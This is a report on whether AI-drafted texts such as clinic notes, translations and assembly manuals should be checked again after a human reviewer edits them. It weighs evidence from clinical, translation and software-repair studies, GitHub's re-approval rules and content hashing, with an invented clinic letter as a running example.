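# Re-checking human-edited AI outputs before release

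## How a machine-written draft is checked, edited and released

Many organisations now have an AI system write the first version of a document and a person correct it before anyone relies on it. Doctors use ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinic note or letter. Translators repair machine translations, and recruiters use language models to rewrite résumés for a particular job. In this report, the draft is the AI system's first version. The source is the material the draft has to be faithful to (the recording of the consultation, the foreign-language text, the candidate's own résumé). The reviewer is the person who reads the draft and may change it, and an edit is any change the reviewer makes.

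Many systems also run automated checks, which are tests that a program applies to a text. Some apply fixed rules, such as requiring a manual to give a tightening torque for every bolt. Others look up a name or citation in a database. Others ask a large language model (LLM) to list the text's problems, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge.

The work usually runs in this order:

1. The AI system writes the draft from the source.
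2. The check runs on the draft and attaches warnings to suspect passages.
3. The reviewer reads the draft and the warnings, and edits the text.
4. The system releases the edited text to a patient, a customer or the next program in line.

This approach makes sense because the check takes little effort and directs the reviewer's attention, and someone accountable for the result makes the final decision. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires users to review and approve a scribe's output before any further action. Under its *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, staff must check notes and letters before adding anything to the patient's record, and they remain responsible for its accuracy.

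The problem arises between steps 3 and 4. The check ran on the draft, so if the reviewer then changes anything, the system releases a text that has never been checked. This is true even of a very small edit, such as deleting the word "not". A re-check, which is a check run on the edited text, could catch errors introduced by editing, but only those the check is able to detect. Whether to run one is disputed.

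### An assembly manual, from computer model to PDF

*Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a prototype turns a CAD file, the computer model of a product, into a printable assembly manual. A program first extracts a structured record of the parts, with quantities, materials and torques, and of the constraints on which parts must be fitted before others. A sorting algorithm turns these constraints into an assembly order. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then writes one sentence per step. It receives only the section of the record for that step and is instructed not to add facts that aren't in it.

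Two tiers of checks follow. In the first, a program matches part names against patterns. It gives a warning for "bolt", "screw" or "nut" if the record has no torque value, and an electrical-safety warning for "motor", "battery" or "cable". In the second, a model from the same family as the one that wrote the draft checks each finished sentence for missing safety information, ambiguous language, missing parts and inconsistent quantities. The results appear as flags on the steps.

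The reviewer may then rewrite a sentence, resolve a flag, add a new flag or drag the steps into a different order, which replaces the computed order in the manual. The system blocks PDF export until the reviewer has resolved the required flags.

The prototype's one reported run, on a six-part product, shows why a person needs this much authority. The name rule gave the motor bracket a warning to disconnect the power only because the bracket's name contains the word "motor". Somebody has to be able to dismiss false alarms, which are warnings about passages that are correct.

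Does the system check edited steps again? D'Souza and colleagues do not say. What they do describe points towards no. They write the pipeline as a chain of functions, each taking the output of the one before:

D = Γ_H(Γ_Q(Γ_V(Γ_L(Γ_O(Γ_S(S))))))

S is the information from the CAD file and D is the finished manual. Starting from S, the functions extract the record, compute the order, write the sentences, attach the pictures, run the checks (Γ_Q) and apply the human review (Γ_H), in that order. No function operates on the result of the human review. The paper's timings list six writing calls and six checking calls to the model for six steps, or one check per sentence. This is limited evidence against a re-check, since the timings seem to cover only the automated run, before the reviewer starts. The code could also contain a re-check that the paper doesn't mention. In the published design, though,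 the export gate depends on whether the reviewer has resolved the flags, and the automated flags concern the sentences as the model wrote them.

The record gives a torque of 2.5 Nm for the bolts. If a reviewer changed this to 25 Nm in the draft, the draft would contradict the record, and no step in the published design would raise a new flag. A reviewer could also move the cover plate ahead of the shaft coupler, which would violate the stored constraints without changing the wording of any sentence. A re-check that compared only the wording of each sentence would miss this error. D'Souza and colleagues warn that a system that learned from edits could reinforce reviewers' mistakes.

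Hiring software can follow the same order. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, built an experimental pipeline in which a model rewrites a résumé for a given job and later stages produce interview questions and feedback. In one version, the pipeline stops after the rewrite, a reviewer corrects the text against a list of facts from the original résumé, and the corrected text goes on to the next stage. Takano also had an LLM judge grade the résumés before and after review, to measure the reviewer's work for the study and not to decide whether a résumé could move on.

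Takano's pipeline also logged each edit as a diff, a record of exactly what changed, together with a content hash. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and it changes when the text does. If the checked text and the released text have different hashes, the check was not run on the released version.

### Five things that can happen to a passage

Correcting machine output, which translation researchers call post-editing, is now a large part of translation work, so they have developed terms to describe it. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared translators and linguists with language-technology experts as they corrected French machine translations of English scientific abstracts, and sorted the results under five labels. *The Machine Translation Post-Editing Annotation System (MTPEAS)*, by Bodart, Piette and Lefer, uses a finer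 version of the same scheme, based on questions a teacher asks about each passage of a student's work. The teacher first asks whether the machine translation contained an error. If it did, the teacher asks whether the student changed it and whether the result is satisfactory. If it did not, the teacher asks whether the student's change adds value and, if not, whether it introduces a new error.

| Passage in the draft | After review | Label in Minder and colleagues (MT = machine translation) | Label in Bodart and colleagues | Error in the final text? |
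|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Fixed | Incorrect MT accurately modified | Successful edit | No |
| Wrong | Changed but still wrong | Incorrect MT poorly modified | Incomplete or unsuccessful edit | Yes |
| Wrong | Left alone | Incorrect MT not modified | Missing edit | Yes |
| Right | Acceptably changed | Correct MT accurately modified | Value-adding or unnecessary edit | No |
| Right | Made wrong | Correct MT poorly modified | Error-introducing edit | Yes |

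(A right passage that the reviewer leaves alone needs no label.)

A surviving error is one that was in the draft and remains after review. An introduced error is one that the edit added, and de Almeida used the term this way in a 2013 classification that Bodart and colleagues summarise. A correct passage that becomes wrong always contains an introduced error, but a wrong passage that is changed and stays wrong is harder to classify. The student editing it may have had the right idea but not gone far enough, or may have replaced the old error with a new one. Bodart and colleagues call the first an incomplete edit and the second an unsuccessful edit. Counting only the correct passages that became wrong will therefore miss some of the errors that reviewers introduce.

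Applying the labels also takes judgement. Bodart and colleagues had two raters, both of whom had helped develop the categories, label 30 student texts independently. On the 1,778 passages that both marked, they chose the same category 76% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, which corrects for agreement by chance). In 74 cases, one rater saw a new error where the other saw an unnecessary change. One student, for example, had changed the French for "an important part" of legal translation to "an important step". Reasonable people can differ about whether that is an error, but they have less room to differ about a changed drug dose.

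### A clinic letter in four sentences

Here is an invented case. Mr Hall sees his doctor about a painful knee while a scribe records the conversation. The source is the recording together with his medication record. The scribe drafts this letter:

> Mr Hall came to the clinic today with pain in his right knee. The pain began six weeks ago after a fall. He takes ramipril 5 mg once a day for high blood pressure. I have referred him for physiotherapy and will see him again in two months.

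In the recording, Mr Hall talks about his left knee. The check compares each sentence of the draft letter with the source, attaches a warning to the first because it says "right", and passes the other three. The doctor changes "right" to "left" and clears the warning. She also changes "see him again" to "review him", which does no harm. Then, still thinking of the previous patient's prescription, she mistakenly changes "5 mg" to "10 mg", and the letter goes out.

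The reviewer corrected the error about the knee, made an acceptable change to the last sentence, which was already right, and replaced the correct dose with a wrong one. The letter still contains one error, and the new one is arguably worse because another doctor may prescribe from it. The log looks perfect because it shows one warning raised and one resolved. A reader wouldn't find the sentence odd, since 10 mg of ramipril a day is an ordinary dose, so the mistake can only be found by comparing the letter with the medication record.

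The new dose is a false claim, and the record contradicts it. If the doctor had instead added that Mr Hall "tolerates it well", and the recording contained nothing about side effects, that claim would be unsupported, though it might still be true.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the distinction formally. Let R be the reference text and c a claim. R ⊨ c means that R provides sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. A claim is unsupported when R ⊨ c fails, which is a weaker condition than R ⊨ ¬c. A text fails a faithfulness test if any claim in it is unsupported. It fails a factual correctness test only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific but untrue statement of fact. A true addition that the reference lacks therefore fails the faithfulness test but passes the correctness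 test.

Valjakka and colleagues write about question-answering benchmarks, and they accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries. A clinic letter is close to a summary, but the doctor was in the room. She may have asked Mr Hall about side effects at the door, after the recording had stopped. A check against the recording would then wrongly flag a sentence she knows to be correct. Much of the case for trusting reviewers rests on situations like this one, where the reviewer knows more than the source contains.

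A fabrication is invented content that a text presents as fact. Suppose the letter read "on the advice of his cardiologist, Dr Lowe", and no Dr Lowe existed. *HAD* (2025), which classifies model errors, calls this a fabricated entity. If Dr Lowe existed but had never given that advice, the error would be a fictional attribution. Both are also unsupported. "Tolerates it well" is unsupported too, but it doesn't invent a person or an event. A doctor will seldom invent a colleague while correcting a letter. It is more likely that the scribe's draft already contained Dr Lowe and the doctor missed the name, which would make it a surviving error.

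### Three views of the last step

One view is that the reviewer's edit should stand, because the reviewer has the knowledge and the responsibility. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, follows this principle. Language models comment on each section and identify missing information, but they may not approve a manuscript for release. If their recommendations conflict with the manuscript owner's judgement, the owner decides.

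The opposing view is that every edited text should pass the check again before release, whoever edited it. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) sketches such an arrangement but does not build or test it. After each revision, the revised claims go through the same verification again, and the memo is released once no claim remains refuted. The number of rounds is limited, and a memo that still has problems at the limit goes to a person. The revisions appear to come from the generating model, so the sketch supports re-checking a human reviewer's edits only by analogy.

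Between the two stands the view that only some edits need a re-check, namely those that could do harm if they were wrong.

The three policies would treat Mr Hall's letter differently. If the edit stands without another check, the letter goes out with "10 mg" in it. If every edited text is checked again, a comparison with the medication record should catch the dose, though it would also have flagged "tolerates it well". If only some edits are checked again, the result depends on the rule that selects them. A rule that selects changed numbers would catch "10 mg" and let "review him" through without delay, but it would also miss a change from "left" to "right".

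## The case for letting the reviewer's edit stand

A defender of this policy has to accept that a letter like Mr Hall's will sometimes go out with a wrong dose, and argue that the alternative is worse. The defender can argue that the doctor knows more than the recording contains, that her review has already improved the draft, and that she is responsible for the letter regardless of a program's output. These points are largely true, but it is less clear whether any of them counts against a re-check.

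### What the doctor knows and the recording lacks

Researchers can see what reviewers change in an ambient scribe's draft by comparing it with the final note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of 200 edited visit notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine. A program compared them word by word and found 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. Eight coders then labelled 713 edited passages by subject, using several labels where needed. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Clinicians changed style much less often. They swapped everyday and medical words in 7.2% of the passages and changed the warmth or politeness of the text in 3.1%.

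Most of these clinicians' edits changed clinical content. In one example, a clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", meaning epilepsy that starts in one part of the brain and resists drugs. In another, after a blood test came back negative, a clinician changed the diagnosis from dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, to a suspected drug reaction.

Reviewers vary widely in how much they change. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The vendor could supply note-by-note editing figures for only 960 of them. In those, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average, and another changed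 69.3%.

The original check still applies to unedited notes, so the argument over re-checking concerns the other 85%. The median change, 9% of the words, is a poor guide to the risk in those notes. It amounts to 27 words in a 300-word letter, but Mr Hall's doctor got his dose wrong by changing only one number.

Doctors may also edit a good draft heavily. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing figures. There were only three of these specialists, and the two sets of notes may not overlap, but the results suggest that doctors make some edits more to suit their own style than to fix errors.

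When edits do add facts, the reasons matter more than the amounts. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edit. The AI scribe could use only what people said during the visit, so it missed the location of pain when a patient pointed to the sore place and nobody named it. It also missed examination findings unless the doctor spoke them aloud. Clinicians also restored "pertinent negatives", the symptoms a patient had denied having, and several wanted the scribe to read the patient's existing record.

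Suppose Mr Hall's doctor had made four additions to her letter, all of them true:

| Addition | How she knows | Would a check against the recording pass it? |
|---|---|---|
| "He has had no fever." | He said so, and the scribe left it out | Yes |
| "The knee is swollen." | She felt it and did not say so aloud | No |
| "He had surgery on this knee in 2019." | His chart shows it | No, unless the check also reads the chart |
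| "A torn cartilage is the likely cause." | Her own judgement | Only if she said it during the visit |

The sentence about the swollen knee would set off the same false alarm as "tolerates it well", because the transcript contains no evidence for either. In the notation of Valjakka and colleagues, the check tests whether T ⊨ c, where T is the transcript and c is the claim. But whether the letter is right depends on whether K ⊨ c, where K is everything the doctor knows, including T. The check will therefore flag any true claim that follows from K but not from T.

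A more capable model wouldn't help, because the missing evidence is not in its input. The warnings also fall on additions that the scribe could not have supplied, which are a large part of why a doctor reviews the draft.

This is a strong argument against one kind of re-check, but clinics can weaken it by improving the source. Some of the clinicians in the interviews already say aloud what the microphone would otherwise miss, as in "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm", so a check would find those words. Guo and colleagues warn that this habit could confuse patients if it fills the visit with jargon. Access to the chart would cover past operations and current prescriptions.

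The doctor's extra knowledge explains why a true sentence may have no support in the source, but it doesn't excuse a wrong dose that she entered because she was thinking about another patient. A re-check could therefore warn only about edits that contradict the source. It should flag "10 mg", since the medication record gives 5 mg, and pass the swollen knee. It would miss false additions on subjects the source doesn't cover, and its warnings would sometimes be wrong. If she had raised the dose at the door, after the recording stopped, the medication record would be out of date and "10 mg" would be correct. But this re-check should interrupt her far less often, and her extra knowledge is a much weaker argument against it.

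Some additions also have more to do with paperwork than with what the doctor observed. Of the 30 clinicians, 25 mentioned coding, legal or evidentiary requirements as a reason to edit. One said that notes of consent discussions in oncology have to "list everything, just to be able to bill", which often means more detail than doctors naturally give a patient. Such an edit may accurately spell out what was said briefly, or describe a fuller conversation than the patient had. The recording is the best independent evidence of which happened, so in these cases a warning that it doesn't support the edit would be worth reading.

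Nobody knows how many of the 713 edits were right, because Guo and colleagues had no audio and did not verify either the drafts or the clinicians' changes. Their figures show where clinicians edit the drafts, but not how many errors those edits corrected.

### What review removed from dictated notes

There is better evidence that review removes errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

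The numbers come from a study of dictation that predates AI scribes, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). It examined 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016 at two American health systems. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers also transcribed each recording themselves, replaying it at different speeds, and compared all three versions with their own. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care.

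| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Most of the improvement came before the doctor saw the text. The number of notes with a clinically significant error fell by 106 at the transcriptionist's stage and by 15 at the doctor's. O'Kane and colleagues give only the first and last percentages, which makes it easy to credit the doctor with the whole drop. When a doctor alone reviews a scribe's draft, no transcriptionist has corrected it first. Zhou and colleagues warned that errors might increase if clinicians did all the editing and could not review their notes adequately.

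The errors also differed from those of an AI scribe. The software transcribed one person's dictation and made mistakes such as "cereal" for "serial", whereas an AI scribe summarises a conversation in fluent prose and typically fails by leaving something out. In the Davis pilot, physicians rated 356 drafts and reported that 18% had an omission and 11.5% had invented content. As O'Kane and colleagues point out, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% therefore can't be used to estimate what a doctor achieves with a scribe's draft today.

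Even so, there is good reason to think review still helps. Physicians in the pilot judged that 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that posed a serious risk if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Deleting that sentence makes the patient safer, whatever else the doctor changes in the draft.

But this comparison is between the draft and the edited text, whereas the choice is whether to check the edited text again before release. That choice depends on how many errors the edited text still contains, including any the reviewer added, and how many of them a check could find.

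A net improvement doesn't separate the old errors from the new ones, because:

errors after = errors before − errors removed + errors introduced

Clinically significant errors fell from 41 in the transcriptionist's version to 21 in the signed one. The doctors may have removed 20 and introduced none, or removed 30 and introduced 10. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many errors the doctors removed and introduced, and only studies that track individual errors through the edit can determine this. Editing certainly introduced some errors. For instance, one transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him" while correcting a sentence.

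The doctors also added information to 59 of the notes before signing. Such additions make the reviewer valuable, but Zhou and colleagues recorded them as a separate category and report no test of whether they were true. A wrong dose that a doctor added from memory might not appear among the 21 errors. Half of the notes were signed more than 23 hours after they came back from the transcriptionist, so some of those memories were at least a day old.

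A defender can reply that review had left little for a re-check to find. Only 17 of the 217 signed notes contained a known clinically significant error. A warning of such an error in any of the other 200 would probably be false, and the doctor would have to spend time reading it. This objection is serious, but how serious depends on how accurate the check is.

For some errors, though, a check can be almost perfect. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a blank marked with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. A simple text search would have found all sixteen notes, and an unfilled blank is an error even if the doctor knows things the checker doesn't.

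### Who answers for the text

Even if the check were perfect, the doctor who signs the letter would still be responsible for its accuracy, and clinicians edit with this in mind. One clinician Guo and colleagues interviewed had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" where others might write that it isn't lupus, as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently.

This responsibility makes sense only if the doctor also has control. If a program could reword the letter or hold it back indefinitely, the doctor would be responsible for a letter she did not control. The program could not explain the decision to Mr Hall or lose its licence over it. It is also plausible that a doctor who knows she is the last reader reads more carefully than one who expects software to catch her mistakes, although neither the dictation study nor the Davis pilot tested this.

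However, a signature makes someone responsible for an error but doesn't help find it. All 17 of the dictated notes that still had clinically significant errors were signed. Another doctor signed a note that listed a "grown mass" instead of the dictated "groin mass". Mr Hall's doctor is fully responsible for "10 mg", but knowing that does little for Mr Hall if he takes twice his dose.

The argument from responsibility is about who decides, and a re-check can leave the decision with the reviewer. Suppose the doctor finishes editing and the program shows her one line saying that the letter lists 10 mg but the medication record lists 5 mg. She corrects the letter or confirms it, and it goes out as she chooses, so she still makes the final decision and has better information when she does. The warning takes some of her attention, and a record that she dismissed it could count against her later.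 These are reasons to keep warnings few and accurate, but they don't show that the program has taken over the decision.

European Union law applies a version of the argument from responsibility to published text. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, organisations that use AI to write or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

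This rule, Article 50(4), has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A grace period until 2 December covered only the separate duty in Article 50(2), which requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

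The rule does not cover Mr Hall's letter, because private correspondence does not count as published. It does cover a newspaper's AI-written summary of a council decision and a weather agency's AI-written storm warning. The European Commission (2026) set a fairly demanding standard for the exemption in guidelines issued on 20 July 2026. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking, cursory approval and automated review do not qualify. A publisher cannot meet this standard by having a second AI system edit the articles and a person check the grammar.

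That supports the defender on one point, since no automated check can replace the editor, but it doesn't show that the editor's own changes are safe. The exemption determines whether readers see a label, and an editor who reviews an article thoroughly and then mistypes a figure may still qualify for it. The exemption's guidelines neither require nor forbid another check after the edit.

If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exemption and has to treat the text as AI-generated. A re-check that silently corrected the mistyped figure could therefore void the exemption. One that only flagged the figure would leave the text as the editor approved it, so on a natural reading the exemption would still apply. The safest arrangement is to run the re-check before sign-off and have the editor make any correction herself.

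## The case for checking every edited version

The argument for re-checking every edit is that a passed check or an approval applies only to one exact version of a text. If the screen still shows a green tick after Mr Hall's doctor types "10 mg", the tick applies to the letter as it was before the edit.

### Tying a result to one version

A system can enforce this principle with a content hash, the kind of fingerprint that Takano's hiring pipeline stored for each edit. A hash function turns a text into a number by a fixed procedure, so the same text always gives the same number. Computers already store each character as a number; for example, "5" is 53, a space is 32, "m" is 109 and "g" is 103. A toy hash function, simple enough to work by hand, starts from zero. For each character, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the character's number and keeps the last four digits.

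| Character | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 × 31 + 53 = 53 | 53 |
| space | 53 × 31 + 32 = 1,675 | 1675 |
| m | 1,675 × 31 + 109 = 52,034 | 2034 |
| g | 2,034 × 31 + 103 = 63,157 | 3157 |

The fingerprint of "5 mg" is 3157. Changing the text to "6 mg" gives 2948, "10 mg" gives 6731, and adding a full stop to "5 mg" gives 7913. Four digits allow only 10,000 fingerprints, so many different texts would share one. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which scrambles the text far more thoroughly and has 2^256 (about 10^77) possible results. With such a function, an edited letter has practically no chance of keeping its old fingerprint by accident.

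Write h(t) for the hash of a text t. The system can then tie a result to a version like this:

1. When the check runs on the draft t, the system stores the result together with h(t).
2. The reviewer edits the draft, which produces a new text t′.
3. Just before release, the system computes h(t′).
4. If h(t′) = h(t), the stored result still applies. If not, the system treats the text as unchecked.

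The result also depends on the source the check compared the text with. Suppose nobody touches the letter, but another doctor raises Mr Hall's dose overnight and updates the medication record. The letter's hash is the same, but "5 mg" is now out of date. A careful system would therefore also store the version of the check and a hash of the source. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, do something similar for a benchmark of coding agents, which are AI systems that change software on request. They fix every file in the benchmark by its hash, so that anyone repeating the tests uses exactly the same code.

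A hash changes with any edit, harmful or harmless, so "Review him" voids the old result just as "10 mg" does. A mismatch also doesn't show that rechecking is worth the time, since the system could instead release the letter marked "edited since last check". Whether to recheck depends largely on how often corrections go wrong, which programmers have been measuring for decades.

### Fagan's last step

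Michael Fagan moved from hardware engineering to software in 1971 and went on to devise a formal method of inspection at IBM. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), he recalls colleagues signing off requirements because the deadline had arrived, "but rarely with a clear understanding of the contents". He set out his remedy in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). A team of about four people reads a design or a piece of code in five operations:

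1. The designer gives the team an overview.
2. Each member studies the material alone.
3. The team goes through it together and records errors, without trying to solve them.
4. The author fixes the errors (Fagan calls this rework).
5. The moderator follows up, making sure that the author has resolved every one.

The moderator is a trained programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. If the author has reworked more than 5% of the material, the whole team meets again and reinspects all of it. If the author has reworked less, the moderator can verify the repairs alone or call the team back. Someone other than the author therefore checks every repair.

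Fagan said one purpose of the follow-up was to reduce "bad fixes", and he listed that reduction among the differences between inspections and the looser "walk-throughs" that other teams used. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978) required the moderator to formally approve the reworked material before work on the next phase could begin. The step remains in NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists*, where the moderator and author check whether the corrections have introduced new defects. NASA calls for a full repeat if the rework will leave the product so different from the inspected version that nobody can safely judge its quality.

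Many clinic notes would need a complete second inspection under Fagan's 5% threshold. Physicians in the Davis pilot changed a median of 9% of the words, so at least half of the notes would exceed it. Mr Hall's doctor changed about four words in 48, or 8%. If she had changed only the dose, she would have altered 2% of the letter, but under Fagan's rules somebody would still have looked at the new dose before the letter went out.

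### How often repairs go wrong

Software engineers usually quote a figure from Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement. His *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* puts the US average at 7%, meaning that about one repair in fourteen contains a new bug, and refers readers to his books for more data. The range matters more here than the average. An expert repairing simple code may introduce a bug in less than 1% of cases, while a novice repairing a complicated, error-prone module may do so in more than 25%. In one lawsuit where Jones was an expert witness, a vendor's first four attempts to fix a bug in a financial package failed, and each added new bugs. The fifth worked, nine months after the first, but by then the client had restated its accounts for earlier years.

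*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) found a higher rate in operating systems. The study sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a mature commercial system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes, depending on the system, were incorrect and affected users. The figure was 39% for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another. According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post summarising the study, almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause problems such as crashes, corrupted data or security holes.

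These two rates measure slightly different things. Jones counts repairs that contain a new bug, but a repair can also fail by leaving the old bug in place. *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, by Gu, Barr and colleagues, counts both kinds as bad fixes and reports that they made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three open-source projects. Jones's comparable figure, also a share of bugs rather than repairs, is 8%, since he expects 5.00 defects per function point (a unit of software size), 0.40 of them from bad fixes. The two figures agree fairly well, though Jones's total also includes defects in requirements and documents.

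AI systems now make many repairs themselves, and the newer figures are mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested coding agents on bugs that require changes in several places. Of 396 repairs by one agent, Qwen Code, 31.6% improved matters, 58.1% made no difference and 10.4% broke something that had worked. Claude Code and Codex did better. Agents have improved quickly at the related task of adding features. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 broke existing tests in 16% of tasks, down from 27% for its predecessor.

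Cuadron and Gupta's experiment comes closest to measuring the effects of a correction. They gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code from earlier ones. In one version, an agent whose work failed a hidden test learned only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair it. The repairs improved the final results but also added errors. The share of chains that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59% on average, but the share in which the agent at some point broke a test that had been passing also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model.

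Studies of everyday programming disagree about whether people or machines make the safer changes. They mostly count pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the main code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged pull requests by AI agents needed a verified fix within 30 days, at 1.62 times the odds for human ones in the same projects. Several other measures favour the agents or show no difference:

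- *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's.
- In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), projects later undid 1.1% of Claude Code's changes and 1.6% of human ones.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to introduce bugs.
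- *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found no disproportionate rise in bug fixes after AI-written changes.

All of these cover changes in general, not only repairs, so none of them updates Jones's 7%. It hardly matters here which group does better, because neither group's changes are reliably right. Approval doesn't guarantee that a change is right either. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined AI-written repairs that projects had already merged and concluded that being merged is not enough to show that a repair is good.

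These rates probably don't apply closely to a doctor's letter, because a line of code may interact with thousands of others, while a sentence in a letter affects only a few. Rates for edited prose need their own evidence. Yin and colleagues also found that developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect repairs. Mr Hall's doctor knows her patient, which puts her nearer to Jones's expert working on simple code. But *Incorrect bug fixes* lists hurry and narrow focus among the main causes of faulty repairs, and both are familiar in a clinic, where someone intent on changing "right" to "left" may not read the rest of the letter.

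### What GitHub does when approved code changes

GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, has the same gap as the one between the doctor's edit and the letter's release. After a colleague approves a pull request, its author can add something before anyone merges it. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that closes this gap. With it on, GitHub records the diff, the exact set of changes the reviewer saw, at the time of approval. If the diff later changes, GitHub cancels the approval and blocks merging until someone approves the new version.

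In 2022, GitHub introduced a second rule, which lets a project require someone other than the person who made the latest push (upload of changes) to approve it. Earlier approvals remain in force. GitHub presents this as a compromise for complicated pull requests with many reviewers, where cancelling every approval would be tiresome. It says cancelling the approvals is safer for projects worried about someone slipping unapproved content into an approved pull request.

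The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) recommends the cancelling rule in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*. It warns that a developer may add buggy or insecure code after approval, or that an attacker may wait until just before the merge to insert something dangerous. The second threat has little to do with a doctor correcting a letter, but the first is the same problem as Mr Hall's dose. Still, OpenSSF rates the severity as low, and GitHub leaves the setting off by default.

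These rules govern approval by people. Copying them would require a second doctor to read every letter the first had edited, which few clinics could afford. Automated tests are a closer match for a re-check. Git, the program on which GitHub is built, identifies each saved version by a hash, and test results attach to that version. When a programmer adds a change, the new version has no results until the tests run again. Maintainers can block merging until the tests pass, and no colleague has to get involved unless one fails.

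### Code has tests, and most prose does not

The comparison with software is weakest here. A programmer can run code and see what it does. The software project behind *TensorBench*, for example, has between 160 and 280 test functions, most of which feed the program random inputs and compare its output with a trusted reference. Running them again after a small change takes little effort, and the result is usually clear.

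Only a few parts of a letter can be tested the way software can. A program can compare "10 mg" with the medication record or look up a cited court case, but it can't test "tolerates it well". For most sentences, a language model has to compare the text with its source. Cuadron and Gupta's results show how much less reliable a check can be when a model reads the work instead of running tests on it. They asked the ten models to judge finished code without the hidden tests, and the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven of the ten accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations. Comparing a letter with a transcript is a different task and may well be easier, so the 53% figure doesn't apply to it directly. But the result is a good reason not to assume that re-checking prose will work as well as re-running software tests.

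In an invented example, 70 of 1,000 edited letters contain an introduced error, a rate taken from Jones. A re-check that finds half of these errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other letters would catch 35 errors but raise 93 false alarms, and doctors would soon stop reading its warnings. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, it would catch the same 35 errors with about nine false alarms.

False alarms could also prompt people to change sentences that were right. When Cuadron and Gupta told two agents that correct work had failed, the work still passed after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. At that rate, 93 false alarms would spoil about two letters, far fewer than the 35 the check had caught. People may react differently, but false alarms probably do more harm by using up their time and patience.

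Software tests have gaps too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined AI-written repairs that had passed the tests in a widely used benchmark. It generated extra tests to expose differences in behaviour between the AI's repairs and the developers' own, and showed that some of the passing repairs were wrong. Programmers still run their tests after every change, because a test that misses some errors catches others. Fagan's teams found errors without running anything, by reading designs written in English prose as well as code. The lesson that someone should verify a repair therefore applies even without executable tests, though such tests are needed to verify it automatically with little effort.

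### Keeping an approval when nothing has changed

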